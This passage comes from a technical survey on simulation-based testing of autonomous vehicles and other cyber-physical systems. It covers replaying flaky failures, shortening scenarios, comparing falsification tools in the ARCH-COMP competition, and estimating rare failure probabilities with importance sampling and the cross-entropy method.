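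Searching makes this problem worse because it tries many scenarios, runs each one once, and keeps the worst results. If 1,000 scenarios each have a 1% chance of failing, the search will report about ten failures, each with only a 1% chance of recurring in a replay.

A reported failure therefore needs to be replayed several times. A scenario that fails in 20% of runs has about a 33% chance of passing five replays in a row, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing 30.

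An intermittent failure can still be serious. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests whose outcome changed between runs. This is reasonable when building a dataset, but if a car's own software makes it crash in one run out of five, discarding the test hides a dangerous fault. To look for the source of the variation, a tester can feed the same recorded sensor data to the controller several times. If its actions differ, at least some of the variation comes from the controller or its timing.

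Another approach is to run the test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests with the same outcome in both. This is a sensible way to decide what to examine first, but the simulators may share an error, and when they disagree, the one that shows a failure may be right.

### Shortening the scenario

A long scenario makes a failure hard to understand. Delta debugging shortens a failing test by removing parts that aren't needed to reproduce the failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts it to systems whose behavior varies from run to run.

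In one example, a small rover follows a circuit of 20 waypoints and has left the track by the 17th. The method drops everything after the failure and restarts the rover from the 9th waypoint. The rover still fails from there and from the 13th, but not from the 15th, so the method goes back to the 14th. This leaves engineers with four waypoints to examine, the 14th to the 17th.

In the basic version, the method runs each shortened test 30 times and accepts it if two conditions hold. First, the odds of the original test producing the failure must be no more than 1.68 times the odds for the shortened test. For example, if the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened test must fail in at least 12. Second, statistical comparisons must show no significant difference between the measured characteristics of the two tests' failures. The second condition is weak when there are few failures to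 compare.

Valle and colleagues tested the method on lift-dispatching software, the rover and a robot arm. They found that the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals in all three systems, and suggest that this is because a shorter run leaves less time for random differences to build up. The acceptance rule probably also contributes, because it rejects tests that fail much less often than the original but never rejects a test for failing more often.

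Fewer repeats save time but can give a less reliable test. With 10 repeats, a faster version of the method took about two hours per rover circuit, compared with three to seven hours with 30. On one circuit, the shortened tests reproduced the failure in 56% of runs with 10 repeats and in 100% with 30.

### Small changes and physical limits

A tester can also run slight variations of the failing scenario and count how many fail. If the failure disappears when a pedestrian sets off a millisecond later, it may be caused by numerical error, or it may be real but very rare. Halving the simulator's time step helps to distinguish the two, since a failure caused by numerical error will often disappear. This check is particularly useful for the engine model, because Ernst and colleagues note that its equations are hard to solve accurately, so small differences at the start could change the result.

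Some implausible scenarios are easy to recognise from the recorded motion. For example, a simulated pedestrian who goes from standing still to 6 m/s in a tenth of a second accelerates at 60 m/s², about six times gravity. Input signals that change in steps need a similar check, in which the tester replaces each jump with the fastest change the real pedal or motor allows and runs the scenario again. If the failure remains, the tester then checks whether any controller could have avoided it.

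### From the simulator to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined how well simulated failures carry over to a real car. A Lincoln running Apollo turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, paused partway and then continued. The scenarios varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian.

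Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulations in a detailed copy of the test site, and about 2% violated the requirement. They then chose seven scenarios and ran them 23 times on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe scenarios around it | 2 | 5 | 0 |

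When scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were run on the track, 62.5% of the runs were unsafe, including one collision. For scenarios that were safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were safe. If the simulated and track results were unrelated and the runs were independent, the chance that at least five of the six violations would occur in the eight runs of scenarios that were unsafe in simulation would be under 1%. The 62.5% figure is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% if the eight runs were independent, and they covered only two scenarios.

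The one unexpected violation shows that failures in similar scenarios can be a better warning than a scenario's own safety margin. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, further than in one of the scenarios classed as robustly safe, but in one run on the track it came within 1.94 m. Fremont and colleagues had classed the scenario as marginal because similar ones failed.

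To measure the gap between simulation and reality, they simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the pedestrian's actual movements from that run. On average, the real and simulated paths differed by the equivalent of a constant offset of 0.9 to 1.4 m, while repeated simulations differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4 m. The two unsafe scenarios broke the 2.5 m limit by just 0.27 and 0.59 m in simulation, so the safe results in some of their track runs are not surprising.

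The test equipment added its own errors. For example, someone had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

These percentages apply to one car, one manoeuvre and software from 2019, so they cannot serve as a general conversion rate from simulation to reality. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones also behave differently in simulated and real tests. Setting up this track test took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so a tester can take only a few failures to the track. The best candidates are failures that have different causes and many similar scenarios that also fail.

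### Grouping failures and finding their cause

VerifAI saves the parameters of every counterexample in an error table, and grouping similar parameters is an easy first step in removing duplicates. How much the counterexamples vary depends on the sampler. Viswanadha and colleagues found that their multi-armed bandit sampler, which also tries rarely visited parts of the parameter range, produced slightly fewer counterexamples than the cross-entropy sampler but spread them more widely.

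Parameters alone can be misleading because the same scenario can fail for different reasons. In one track run of Fremont and colleagues' first unsafe scenario, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. In another run, Apollo detected the dummy but kept switching between giving way and going first. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six violations on the track to planning, one to perception and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. Grouping failures by the component that went wrong first would send each one to the right engineers.

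When several conditions occur together, changing them separately helps identify the cause. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a drone that loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, during strong gusts and with poor satellite positioning. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, or 240 simulations with 30 repeats of each. If the drone loses the person only when gusts and poor positioning coincide, improving its ability to see through trees will not solve the problem.

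AutonomyLens, an early design without test results, uses a language model to suggest explanations and follow-up tests for failures. Agrawal and colleagues warn that such a model may give a confident but wrong explanation, especially when a failure has several causes. They propose that each explanation refer to specific times and signals in the recording so a developer can check it.

### Retraining and retesting

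If the controller is a neural network, engineers can label each counterexample with the correct action, add it to the training data, and retrain the network. The retrained controller will often pass those scenarios, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because it was trained on them.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A car must stop before a stationary obstacle. It brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. A simple learned controller uses a straight line fitted to examples to decide how far from the obstacle to start braking. Each example gives the stopping distance at one speed, plus a 2 m margin.

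A controller fitted to examples at 10 and 20 m/s starts braking at 2.5v − 14.7 metres, where v is the speed in m/s. A search finds a crash at 25 m/s, where the car brakes 47.8 m away but needs 52.1 m to stop. Engineers add the correct distance for 25 m/s to the examples and refit the line by least squares, which gives 2.86v − 19.1 metres. The table compares the two controllers at speeds from 8 to 30 m/s.

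| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The counterexample at 25 m/s | crashes | stops 0.2 m short |
| Speeds at which the car crashes | above 22 m/s | below 9.1 and above 25.2 m/s |
| Share of the speed range | 36% | 27% |

After retraining, the car still crashes over more than a quarter of the speed range, and it now crashes at some low speeds that were safe before. Retesting only the counterexample would wrongly suggest that retraining had solved the problem. The underlying fault is that a straight line cannot fit a distance that grows with the square of the speed. If the controller could also use v², training it on the same three examples would make it stop 2 m short at every speed.

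Running both versions of the controller on held-out scenarios reveals the remaining failures and the new ones. The tester draws these scenarios before the search begins and keeps them away from the developers. With 1,000 speeds spread evenly over the range in this example, crashes would fall from 364 to 271. Comparing the results scenario by scenario would show that retraining had fixed 144 crashes and caused 51 new ones.

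The held-out set must not contain near copies of the training scenarios. If a search finds 50 versions of the same crash and the tester puts 40 in the training data and 10 in the held-out set, success on those 10 is little evidence that the controller will handle other situations. Repeated use also weakens the set, so once the developers have used its results to choose between versions of the controller, the tester needs to draw new scenarios for the final test.

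A held-out set may contain no examples of a rare failure, so the new controller also needs a new search, with at least the original simulation budget. Before that search, the tester should retrain any predictor, surrogate or adversary that learned from the old controller. The old counterexamples are still useful as regression tests, because a failure on one shows that the repair did not work or that a later change undid it.

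## Comparing test generators

A developer choosing between test generators needs to know how reliably each one finds failures and how many simulations it uses. Much of the published evidence comes from the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, the annual competition between falsification tools. Most tools make random choices, so each team runs ten searches per requirement and stops any search that reaches 1,500 simulations. The organisers report three figures:

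- the falsification rate, which is the number of searches out of ten that found a counterexample;
- the mean number of simulations in the successful searches;
- the median number of simulations in the successful searches.

The mean and median number of simulations per search can differ widely. On one magnet requirement in 2026, ARIsTEO succeeded in all ten searches with a median of 9 simulations and a mean of 141.5, so a few searches needed far more simulations than the rest.

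### The models and results

The gearbox has ten of the competition's 30 requirements. Six more concern five cars in a line, where the tester controls only the leading car's pedals. The engine's fuel controller and the levitating magnet have three each. An F-16 must avoid hitting the ground from a given starting roll, pitch and yaw. A steam condenser must hold its pressure between 87 and 87.5, and a pacemaker must deliver between 8 and 15 beats in ten seconds. The other five requirements are for synthetic models.

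Teams can choose their own input shapes or use fixed ones. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked the 2025 tools on 21 requirements with freely chosen shapes, using falsification rate and breaking ties by mean number of simulations. FReaK, which searches a linear surrogate, came first on 20 of the requirements.

FReaK did not enter in 2026, when CRLFal and GLLMPro joined, so no edition compares all three. But the older models did not change, so the table combines FReaK's 2025 results, from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), with the 2026 results from Khandait and colleagues. Each entry is the mean number of simulations in successful searches, followed in brackets by the number of successes if there were fewer than ten. A dash means the team reported no result.

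| Requirement | Random, free | FReaK, free | Random, fixed | FReaK, fixed | CRLFal, fixed | GLLMPro, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mph limit | none | 4.8 | none | 4.5 | 30.7 | 1 |
| First gear | 923 (1) | 8.7 | 20.5 | 17.7 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| Fourth gear | 932 (3) | 2.4 | 47.9 | 103 | 23.3 | 161 |
| 35 mph if engine speed stays low | 74.4 | 7.4 | 157 | 24.6 | 33.8 | 30.7 |
| Magnet, 3% tolerance | 38.6 | 2.0 | 277 | 37.2 | – | 158 |
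| Five cars: last gap keeps returning to 8 or more | none | 177 | none | 1,350 | 43.6 (8) | – |
| Five cars: wide first gap, then wide last gap | 28.5 | 48.2 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 251 (7) |

Part of FReaK's lead came from its choice of input shape. For fourth gear, it needed 2.4 simulations with its own shape but 103 with the fixed one. For the 120 mph limit, the shape made almost no difference.

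### What random sampling already finds

With free shapes, random sampling succeeded in all ten searches on 12 of the 21 requirements, so a perfect falsification rate on those 12 is no evidence that a tool searches well. The number of simulations is more informative. FReaK needed fewer simulations than random sampling on 11 of the 12, while ATheNA needed more on all 12 if its one failed search counts as 1,500 simulations. ATheNA had hand-written scores to guide it, but its optimiser, simulated annealing, may spend many runs refining a scenario when a new random one would violate the requirement sooner.

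Success rate can distinguish good tools from chance only on the other nine requirements, and random sampling was tested on just five of those. It never broke the 120 mph limit or one five-car requirement, and it broke the other three in one, three and seven searches. Khandait and colleagues note in the 2025 report that random sampling was not assessed on the remaining four: two magnet requirements, the F-16 and the condenser.

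Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list zero successes for random sampling on these four requirements, which makes it look worse than the evidence supports. One of the four is the magnet requirement that their language model broke with its first scenario every time. Random sampling with fixed input shapes broke the same requirement in eight of ten searches.

### Counting the searches that failed

A mean over successful searches leaves out the most expensive ones. In the 2026 results for the magnet with a 3% tolerance and free shapes, ARIsTEO's mean was 25.0 simulations and random sampling's was 38.6, so ARIsTEO looks faster. But ARIsTEO succeeded in only three of ten searches, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. If the failed searches ran to the limit, the totals were:

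- ARIsTEO: 3 × 25 + 7 × 1,500 = 10,575 simulations, or 3,525 for each counterexample;
- random sampling: 10 × 38.6 = 386 simulations, or 38.6 for each counterexample.

Stopping unsuccessful searches sooner would reduce the number of simulations ARIsTEO needs, but would not reverse this result. Its three successful searches took a mean of 25 simulations and a median of 24, so none took more than 50. If a tester stopped each unsuccessful search after 50 simulations and started again, with a 30% chance of success each time, there would be an average of 2.3 failed searches before a successful one, for a total of about 142 simulations.

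*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) avoids the problem by reporting average simulation counts both for successful searches and for all searches. On one requirement, searches using an additive version of robustness all succeeded, averaging 172.1 simulations. Searches using standard robustness averaged 59.9 when they succeeded, but four of 20 failed, and counting those at the limit of 1,000 simulations raises the average to 247.9.

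Some competition entries seem to mix the two conventions. For the harder five-car requirement with fixed shapes, ConBO-LS has one success, a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. The mean and median of a single success would be equal, so these figures must include the nine failed searches, which means the success took about 373 simulations. If ConBO-LS's mean of 1,132 for the 120 mph limit also includes failures, its five successful searches averaged about 763 simulations.

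### How much ten searches can show

Ten searches give only a rough estimate of a tool's success rate. The table shows exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Successes out of ten | Plausible long-run success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

If one tool succeeds in all ten searches, another must fail in at least five of its ten for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. A difference between seven successes and ten could easily be due to chance.

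The means are uncertain too. The number of random simulations before the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so random sampling's observed mean of 28.5 on the last requirement in the results table is compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 17 to 59. The observed mean was lower than that of every competition tool in 2025, including ARIsTEO's 31.4 and FReaK's 48.2, but these differences may be due to chance.

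Some results changed more between editions than chance would plausibly explain. ForeSee broke the 120 mph limit five times in 2025 and eight times in 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. But on a requirement that limits the car to 65 mph if engine speed stays low, ARIsTEO went from ten successes to none with free shapes, under the same stated settings. If its true success rate had not changed, a difference that large would occur about once in 90,000 comparisons. Teams use their own computers and different versions of MATLAB, so a software difference or an unstated setting is a more likely explanation.

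### Unequal budgets and hidden work

A smaller simulation budget lowers a tool's falsification rate, but it can also make the tool look faster, because the mean number of simulations counts only successful searches. If random sampling needs 500 simulations on average to find a failure and every search stops at 100, only about 18% of searches succeed, and those average just under 50 simulations. CRLFal and LLM-Falsifier both stopped at 100, so their means are comparable with those of other tools only where every CRLFal or LLM-Falsifier run succeeded.

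Some published results required more simulations than the competition allows. In 2025, FlexiFal's successful searches on three synthetic models averaged between 4,000 and 7,000 simulations, and FReaK's averaged 1,724 on one five-car requirement.

Tuning also happens before the counted search begins. Kundu and colleagues chose the structure of NNFal's neural networks by trying larger and larger ones and measuring the falsification rate on a fixed set of problems. If a tool is tuned and tested on the same problems, its results will probably overstate how well it would do on a new system. The team's competition results also depend on tuning, and the published counts appear to cover only the final settings.

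ATheNA's hand-written scores require reverse-engineering, an effort that is easy to overlook. Under the competition's rules, teams should choose input settings without using extra knowledge about the solutions, with borderline cases left to common sense. ATheNA's scores are not input settings, but they do use such knowledge. For example, the pacemaker score favours a low setting for the minimum heart rate. With free shapes in 2026, ATheNA broke the pacemaker requirement in all ten searches, after 130 simulations on average, while random sampling broke it in eight, after 572. Testing the other tools with the same score could show how much of this difference came from the search algorithm.

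A test generator's total running time also includes its own calculations. Part-X, which divides up the scenario space as it searches, spent between 39% and 96% of its total time on simulation, depending on the requirement, and the rest on these calculations. The organisers do not compare total times because the teams' computers differ.

### Benchmarks that a language model may have read

Public benchmarks pose a further problem for language models because the answers may be in their training data. The competition reports describe ATheNA's score for every requirement, and some of these descriptions are close to instructions for causing a failure. For the F-16, the advice is to start with the largest roll angle and the smallest pitch angle. LLM-Falsifier violated the F-16 requirement with its first scenario in all ten searches. It may have inferred the answer from the names of the inputs, or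 the answer may have been in its training data.

Removing the names is inconclusive because it also removes information that a tester could legitimately provide. A better test would change the system so that the published answer no longer works. For example, a tester could reverse the gearbox's throttle, so that 0 means full power, and explain this in the prompt. A language model that still proposes 100 is probably relying on memory or habit, while one that proposes 0 has used the description.

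### Models with known failures

If no tool breaks a requirement, an ordinary benchmark can't show whether the tools missed a failure or there was none to find. In 2025, for example, FReaK broke the steam condenser's requirement in all ten searches with free shapes, after 45 simulations on average, but no other tool that tried could break it. The 2026 results don't include FReaK and show no failure for the condenser, so a reader who saw only those might conclude that it was safe.

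FalBenchGen, a tool that generates benchmarks automatically, is one way to address this. It takes a temporal logic formula and a set of input and output signals that satisfy it, then trains a neural network to reproduce those signals. If the formula describes a violation of the requirement, the trained network should contain failures of a known kind. Training is approximate, so the designer still has to run a failing input on the trained network to confirm the failure.

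The competition added five of these models in 2025. Each has one or two inputs, which must stay constant for at least six seconds of a 24-second run, so a scenario consists of only four or eight numbers. They were still difficult:

- On the first model, FlexiFal succeeded in three of ten searches and ForeSee in none.
- On the third, FlexiFal succeeded every time and ForeSee five times.
- No tool broke the second. Its output must, at every moment in the first 18 seconds, either be above 90 or fall below 50 within six seconds. ATheNA's score steered the input towards 0.35 at the start and 0 after six seconds, but this did not help.

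A confirmed failing input for the second model would show whether the tools had missed something. Synthetic models also make it harder for a language model to rely on memory, because anyone can generate new ones after its training ends. But their signals have no physical meaning, so synthetic models cannot show whether a tool uses engineering knowledge well.

A tester can get similar evidence from a realistic system by planting faults in a working controller. In the gearbox, a fault might be a shift threshold that is wrong only at certain throttle settings. The tester keeps the fault if a known scenario fails with it and passes without it. The tester then measures how well a generator detects faults of that kind by the share of planted faults it finds.

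Comparing test generators on planted faults is more informative when the size of each fault is varied. Within 1,500 simulations, random sampling will usually find a fault that causes failures in 0.1% of the scenario space. If the fault causes failures in only 0.01% of the space, random sampling has a 14% chance of finding it, so a generator that finds it in all ten searches is clearly doing better than random sampling. The main weakness of the method is that real faults may be unlike the planted ones.

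### Beyond the first failure

Competition searches stop at the first counterexample, but engineers often need to know how many different things can go wrong. Similarly, *STLts-Div* (Jouve-Genty, Su and colleagues, 2026) generates varied sets of signals that satisfy a formula, because a single signal rarely shows everything the formula allows.

Suppose generator A finds 100 failures, of which 97 have the same cause and the other three each have a different cause. Generator B finds 20 failures, five from each of the same four causes. A finds more failures, but both find the same four types of failure.

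The effective number of types also takes account of how evenly the failures are spread. If pᵢ is the share of failures that belong to type i, it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This gives about 1.2 for A and exactly 4 for B. A low value means that most of the failures a generator finds are of the same few types. Testers should report the effective number alongside the plain count of types, because a rare type may be the most dangerous. Both figures depend on how the tester groups failures, so a fair comparison uses the same grouping rule and the same number of simulations for every generator.

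It also helps to know which failures only one tool can find. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested four search algorithms on nine systems, each with a traditional controller and at least one learned controller. For each controller, each algorithm ran 30 searches of up to 300 simulations. The table shows how many searches succeeded in four cases.

| System and controller | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
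|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, learned | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel controller, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel controller, learned | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine, traditional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

For each algorithm, there was at least one controller that it failed to break in all 30 searches but that another algorithm broke. In the first three rows, the results split by toolbox, so the way Breach and S-TaLiRo set up the search may matter as much as the algorithm. A tester with time for two sets of searches would do better to use each toolbox once than to use one twice.

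Song and colleagues sensibly intended to leave out controllers that had already failed in 100 random simulations, but their results still include four controllers that every algorithm made fail in the first simulation of every search. Those four cannot be used to tell which algorithm is better.

### Why the competition names no winner

The organisers named no winner in 2025 or 2026. In the 2026 report, Khandait and colleagues explain that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others and that direct comparison is difficult because the tools work so differently. Some tools do not support every requirement or input shape, and some need time-consuming tuning for each experiment. The organisers therefore accept partial results and advise engineers to choose the tool that fits their needs.

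This caution is reasonable, but some differences are clear. In 2025, FReaK was the best choice on nearly every requirement when the tester could choose the input shape and simulation took most of the time. The results do not support the same conclusion for fixed input shapes, or when the simulator is so fast that the tool's own calculations take most of the time.

### A minimum protocol

A credible comparison needs at least the following:

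1. **Equal conditions.** Give every tool the same version of the system, the same requirement and input shape, and the same simulation budget.
2. **Simple baselines.** Run random sampling on every requirement, along with a few scenarios that hold each input at its minimum or maximum.
3. **Fresh problems.** Choose each tool's settings on one set of problems and compare the tools on another, which should include some planted faults.
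4. **Enough repetitions.** Telling a 90% success rate from a 70% one takes about 60 searches per tool, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a simulation takes one second, 60 searches of 1,500 simulations take 25 hours on one computer.
5. **Every search reported.** Plot the share of searches that have succeeded against the number of simulations used. Readers can then see the result for any smaller budget, and failed searches remain visible.
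6. **All the work counted.** Include simulations used for training and tuning. Report computing time, fees for language models and engineers' hours separately.
7. **Independent replay.** Publish the failing inputs and count only those that a separate monitor confirms.
8. **More than one failure.** Let some searches continue to the end of the budget and report how many types of failure they find.

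## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A counterexample shows that a system can fail, but not how often it will. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) divides black-box testing into three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Most falsification tools do the first, and adaptive stress testing does the second. Scher and colleagues argue that certification requires estimating the probability of failure, because a real robot is unlikely to never fail.

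A failure probability depends on a distribution over scenarios, which assigns a likelihood to each one. Suppose a car fails in one wet journey out of 1,000 and never on a dry road. If 10% of journeys are wet, it fails once in 10,000 journeys. If half are wet, the same car fails once in 2,000. Testers usually base the distribution on recorded data or expert judgement. The gearbox model in the falsification competition has ranges for throttle and brake but no distribution over them. Real drivers do not choose these inputs uniformly at random, so the share of journeys that would fail can differ from the share of the scenario space that fails.

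### When every run passes

Suppose a tester draws n scenarios independently from the chosen distribution and the system passes them all. If the failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes it very unlikely, so the tester can rule out any p for which the chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

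If a system passes all n independently sampled scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 passes, the bound is 0.3%. Showing that failures occur in at most one scenario in a million takes about three million passes without a failure. The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a series of n scenarios would be free of failures less than 5% of the time.

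A similar calculation works when some runs fail. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The count n must include every run of the version being tested and no runs of other versions. If a controller fails on run 600, engineers repair it, and the new version passes the next 400 runs, only those 400 count towards the new version's bound.

Bortolussi and colleagues, for example, trained attacker and defender networks together and tested them in 1,000 runs. On the cart with the balancing pole, the defender passed every run, so its failure probability is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to ten-second runs against that attacker, from starts drawn uniformly with the cart within 1 m of the centre and the pole within 0.1 radians of vertical. It also still allows frequent failures, since a cart that ran continuously and failed in 0.3% of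 ten-second periods would fail about once an hour.

The same arithmetic explains why road testing alone is impractical. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) puts the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, citing Kalra and Paddock (2016) among other sources. That is roughly the rate of road deaths in the United States; minor crashes are far more common. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 200 million miles without such an accident. A fleet of 100 cars that each drove 20,000 miles a year would need a century to cover that distance. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78% chance of at least one such accident along the way, and so of failing the test.

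Estimating a small probability takes still more runs than bounding it. With n random samples and a failure probability of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires around 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, observing that many failures takes about 100 million simulations.

### Why failures from a directed search do not count

A directed search finds failures in far fewer runs, but the proportion of its runs that fail is not a failure probability. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared three ways of choosing the errors:

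| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the error distribution | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The third method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. The method repeatedly keeps the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrains the model on them.

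All three rows are for the same truck and scenario. The 2,000 random passes put an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision probability under the chosen error distribution, so 94.6% overstates it by a factor of at least 600. Both directed methods concentrate on errors that cause collisions, so their percentages mostly measure how well they target such errors.

Similarly, the 3/n bound does not hold for a search that finds no failures, because its runs are not independent draws from the distribution. A search that uses 1,000 runs to refine one near miss may have explored almost none of the scenario space.

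### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for the bias of a directed search by giving each run a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the real distribution, and q(x) its probability under the distribution the tester samples from. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all failing scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

P(failure) = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)], summed over failing x

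The last expression is the average of the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q, with passing runs counted as zero. A tester can estimate it by drawing n scenarios from q, adding the weights of those that fail, and dividing by n. For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums and probability densities replace the probabilities.

In an invented example, the car in front brakes hard in 0.1% of real encounters, and the controller fails in 20% of those, so the failure probability is 0.0002. The tester makes hard braking happen in half of 1,000 simulations, and about 100 of them fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true probability. Its relative standard error is about 9%. Random sampling would need roughly 555,000 simulations for the same precision.

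The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if q gives some chance to every failure that can occur in reality. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, state this condition and show how the weights work when disturbances occur at many time steps. If the tester changes only the disturbances, the probabilities of everything else cancel, and the weight is a product with one factor per step:

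w = [p(x₁)/q(x₁)] × [p(x₂)/q(x₂)] × … × [p(x_T)/q(x_T)]

At each step, both probabilities may depend on the current state. The product of their ratios becomes unstable over long runs. If the tester doubles the probability of a disturbance at each of 20 steps, a run containing all 20 disturbances has a weight of about one in a million. Another run may have a weight thousands of times larger, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbance values. Scher and colleagues warn that a badly chosen q can make the estimate less precise than random sampling would.

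### The cross-entropy method

The best possible proposal distribution q samples only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every importance weight would then equal the failure probability, so one run would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires knowing the failure probability, so testers look for a simpler distribution that is close to the best one.

The cross-entropy method, which appeared earlier as a way of finding counterexamples, was designed for this purpose. It chooses the settings of a simple distribution, such as the centre and width of a bell curve, to minimise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal one. Only one part of that divergence depends on the settings, so the problem is equivalent to maximising

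Σ wᵢ ln q(xᵢ), summed over the failing runs

For a bell curve, the best centre is the weighted average of the failing scenarios. At first there may be no failing runs, so the method approaches them in stages:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Set a threshold so that, for example, a tenth of the runs have lower robustness. Once a tenth of the runs fail, use zero.
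3. Fit the distribution to the runs below the threshold, using their weights.
4. Repeat until the threshold is zero. Then draw a new batch and compute the weighted estimate.

Delecki and colleagues replace the single bell curve with a neural network that outputs a distribution for each disturbance based on the system's current state. In one test, random torques disturb a balancing pendulum. The network learns to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning, so it finds failures on both sides, while 200 randomly sampled runs contained no failures. Across four systems, the method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than random sampling and the other importance samplers they tried.

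The divergence heavily penalises a distribution that assigns almost no probability to a failure. But the tester can calculate it only from failures already found, so failures the search misses do not affect it.

### A failure region the sampler never visits

Suppose sideways gusts on an aircraft follow a standard bell curve, with positive values for gusts from the left and negative values for gusts from the right. The autopilot fails if a gust from the left exceeds 3.72 (probability 0.0001) or a gust from the right exceeds 3.09 (probability 0.001). The true failure probability is therefore 0.0011.

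Suppose the search settles on the left-hand failures, perhaps because robustness initially falls faster in that direction. The final sampler is a bell curve of the same width, centred at 3.72. In 10,000 runs, about half fail, and the weighted estimate is close to 0.0001 with a 95% margin of about 4%. Despite this narrow margin, the estimate is 11 times too low.

More runs would not help in practice. The estimate is unbiased because the sampler can produce a gust from the right beyond 3.09, but the chance of even one such gust in 10,000 runs is about one in 20 million. If one did occur, that run would have a weight of about 100 million and raise the estimate to around 10,000, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

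Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As failures become rarer, a sampler that covers only one of two failure regions needs exponentially more runs to be accurate, yet the error calculated from its own results is usually small. In their experiment with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with one bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, with an apparent relative error usually below 5%. The method performed well with two bell curves.

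Splitting methods, also called subset simulation, can have the same problem. They break a rare failure into a series of more likely steps and multiply the probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of 10% each give a failure probability of one in a million. Runs that reach one step become starting points for the next, so the search can lose a failure region early. In the same experiment, a splitting method gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

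Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, uses a neural network to learn a region that contains all the failures and may include some safe scenarios. The estimated probability that a scenario falls in this region is then an upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee assumes that making any disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. This assumption is false for the gearbox requirement that limits the car to 35 mph if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, because extra throttle can push the engine above 3,000 rpm and turn a failure into a pass.

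A more widely applicable safeguard is to keep drawing some scenarios from the real distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) draws a fraction α from a region where failures are expected and the rest from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.9 in the gust example, about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs come from the real distribution. These runs have a 63% chance of including at least one right-hand failure, and each such failure would add about 0.001 to the estimate.

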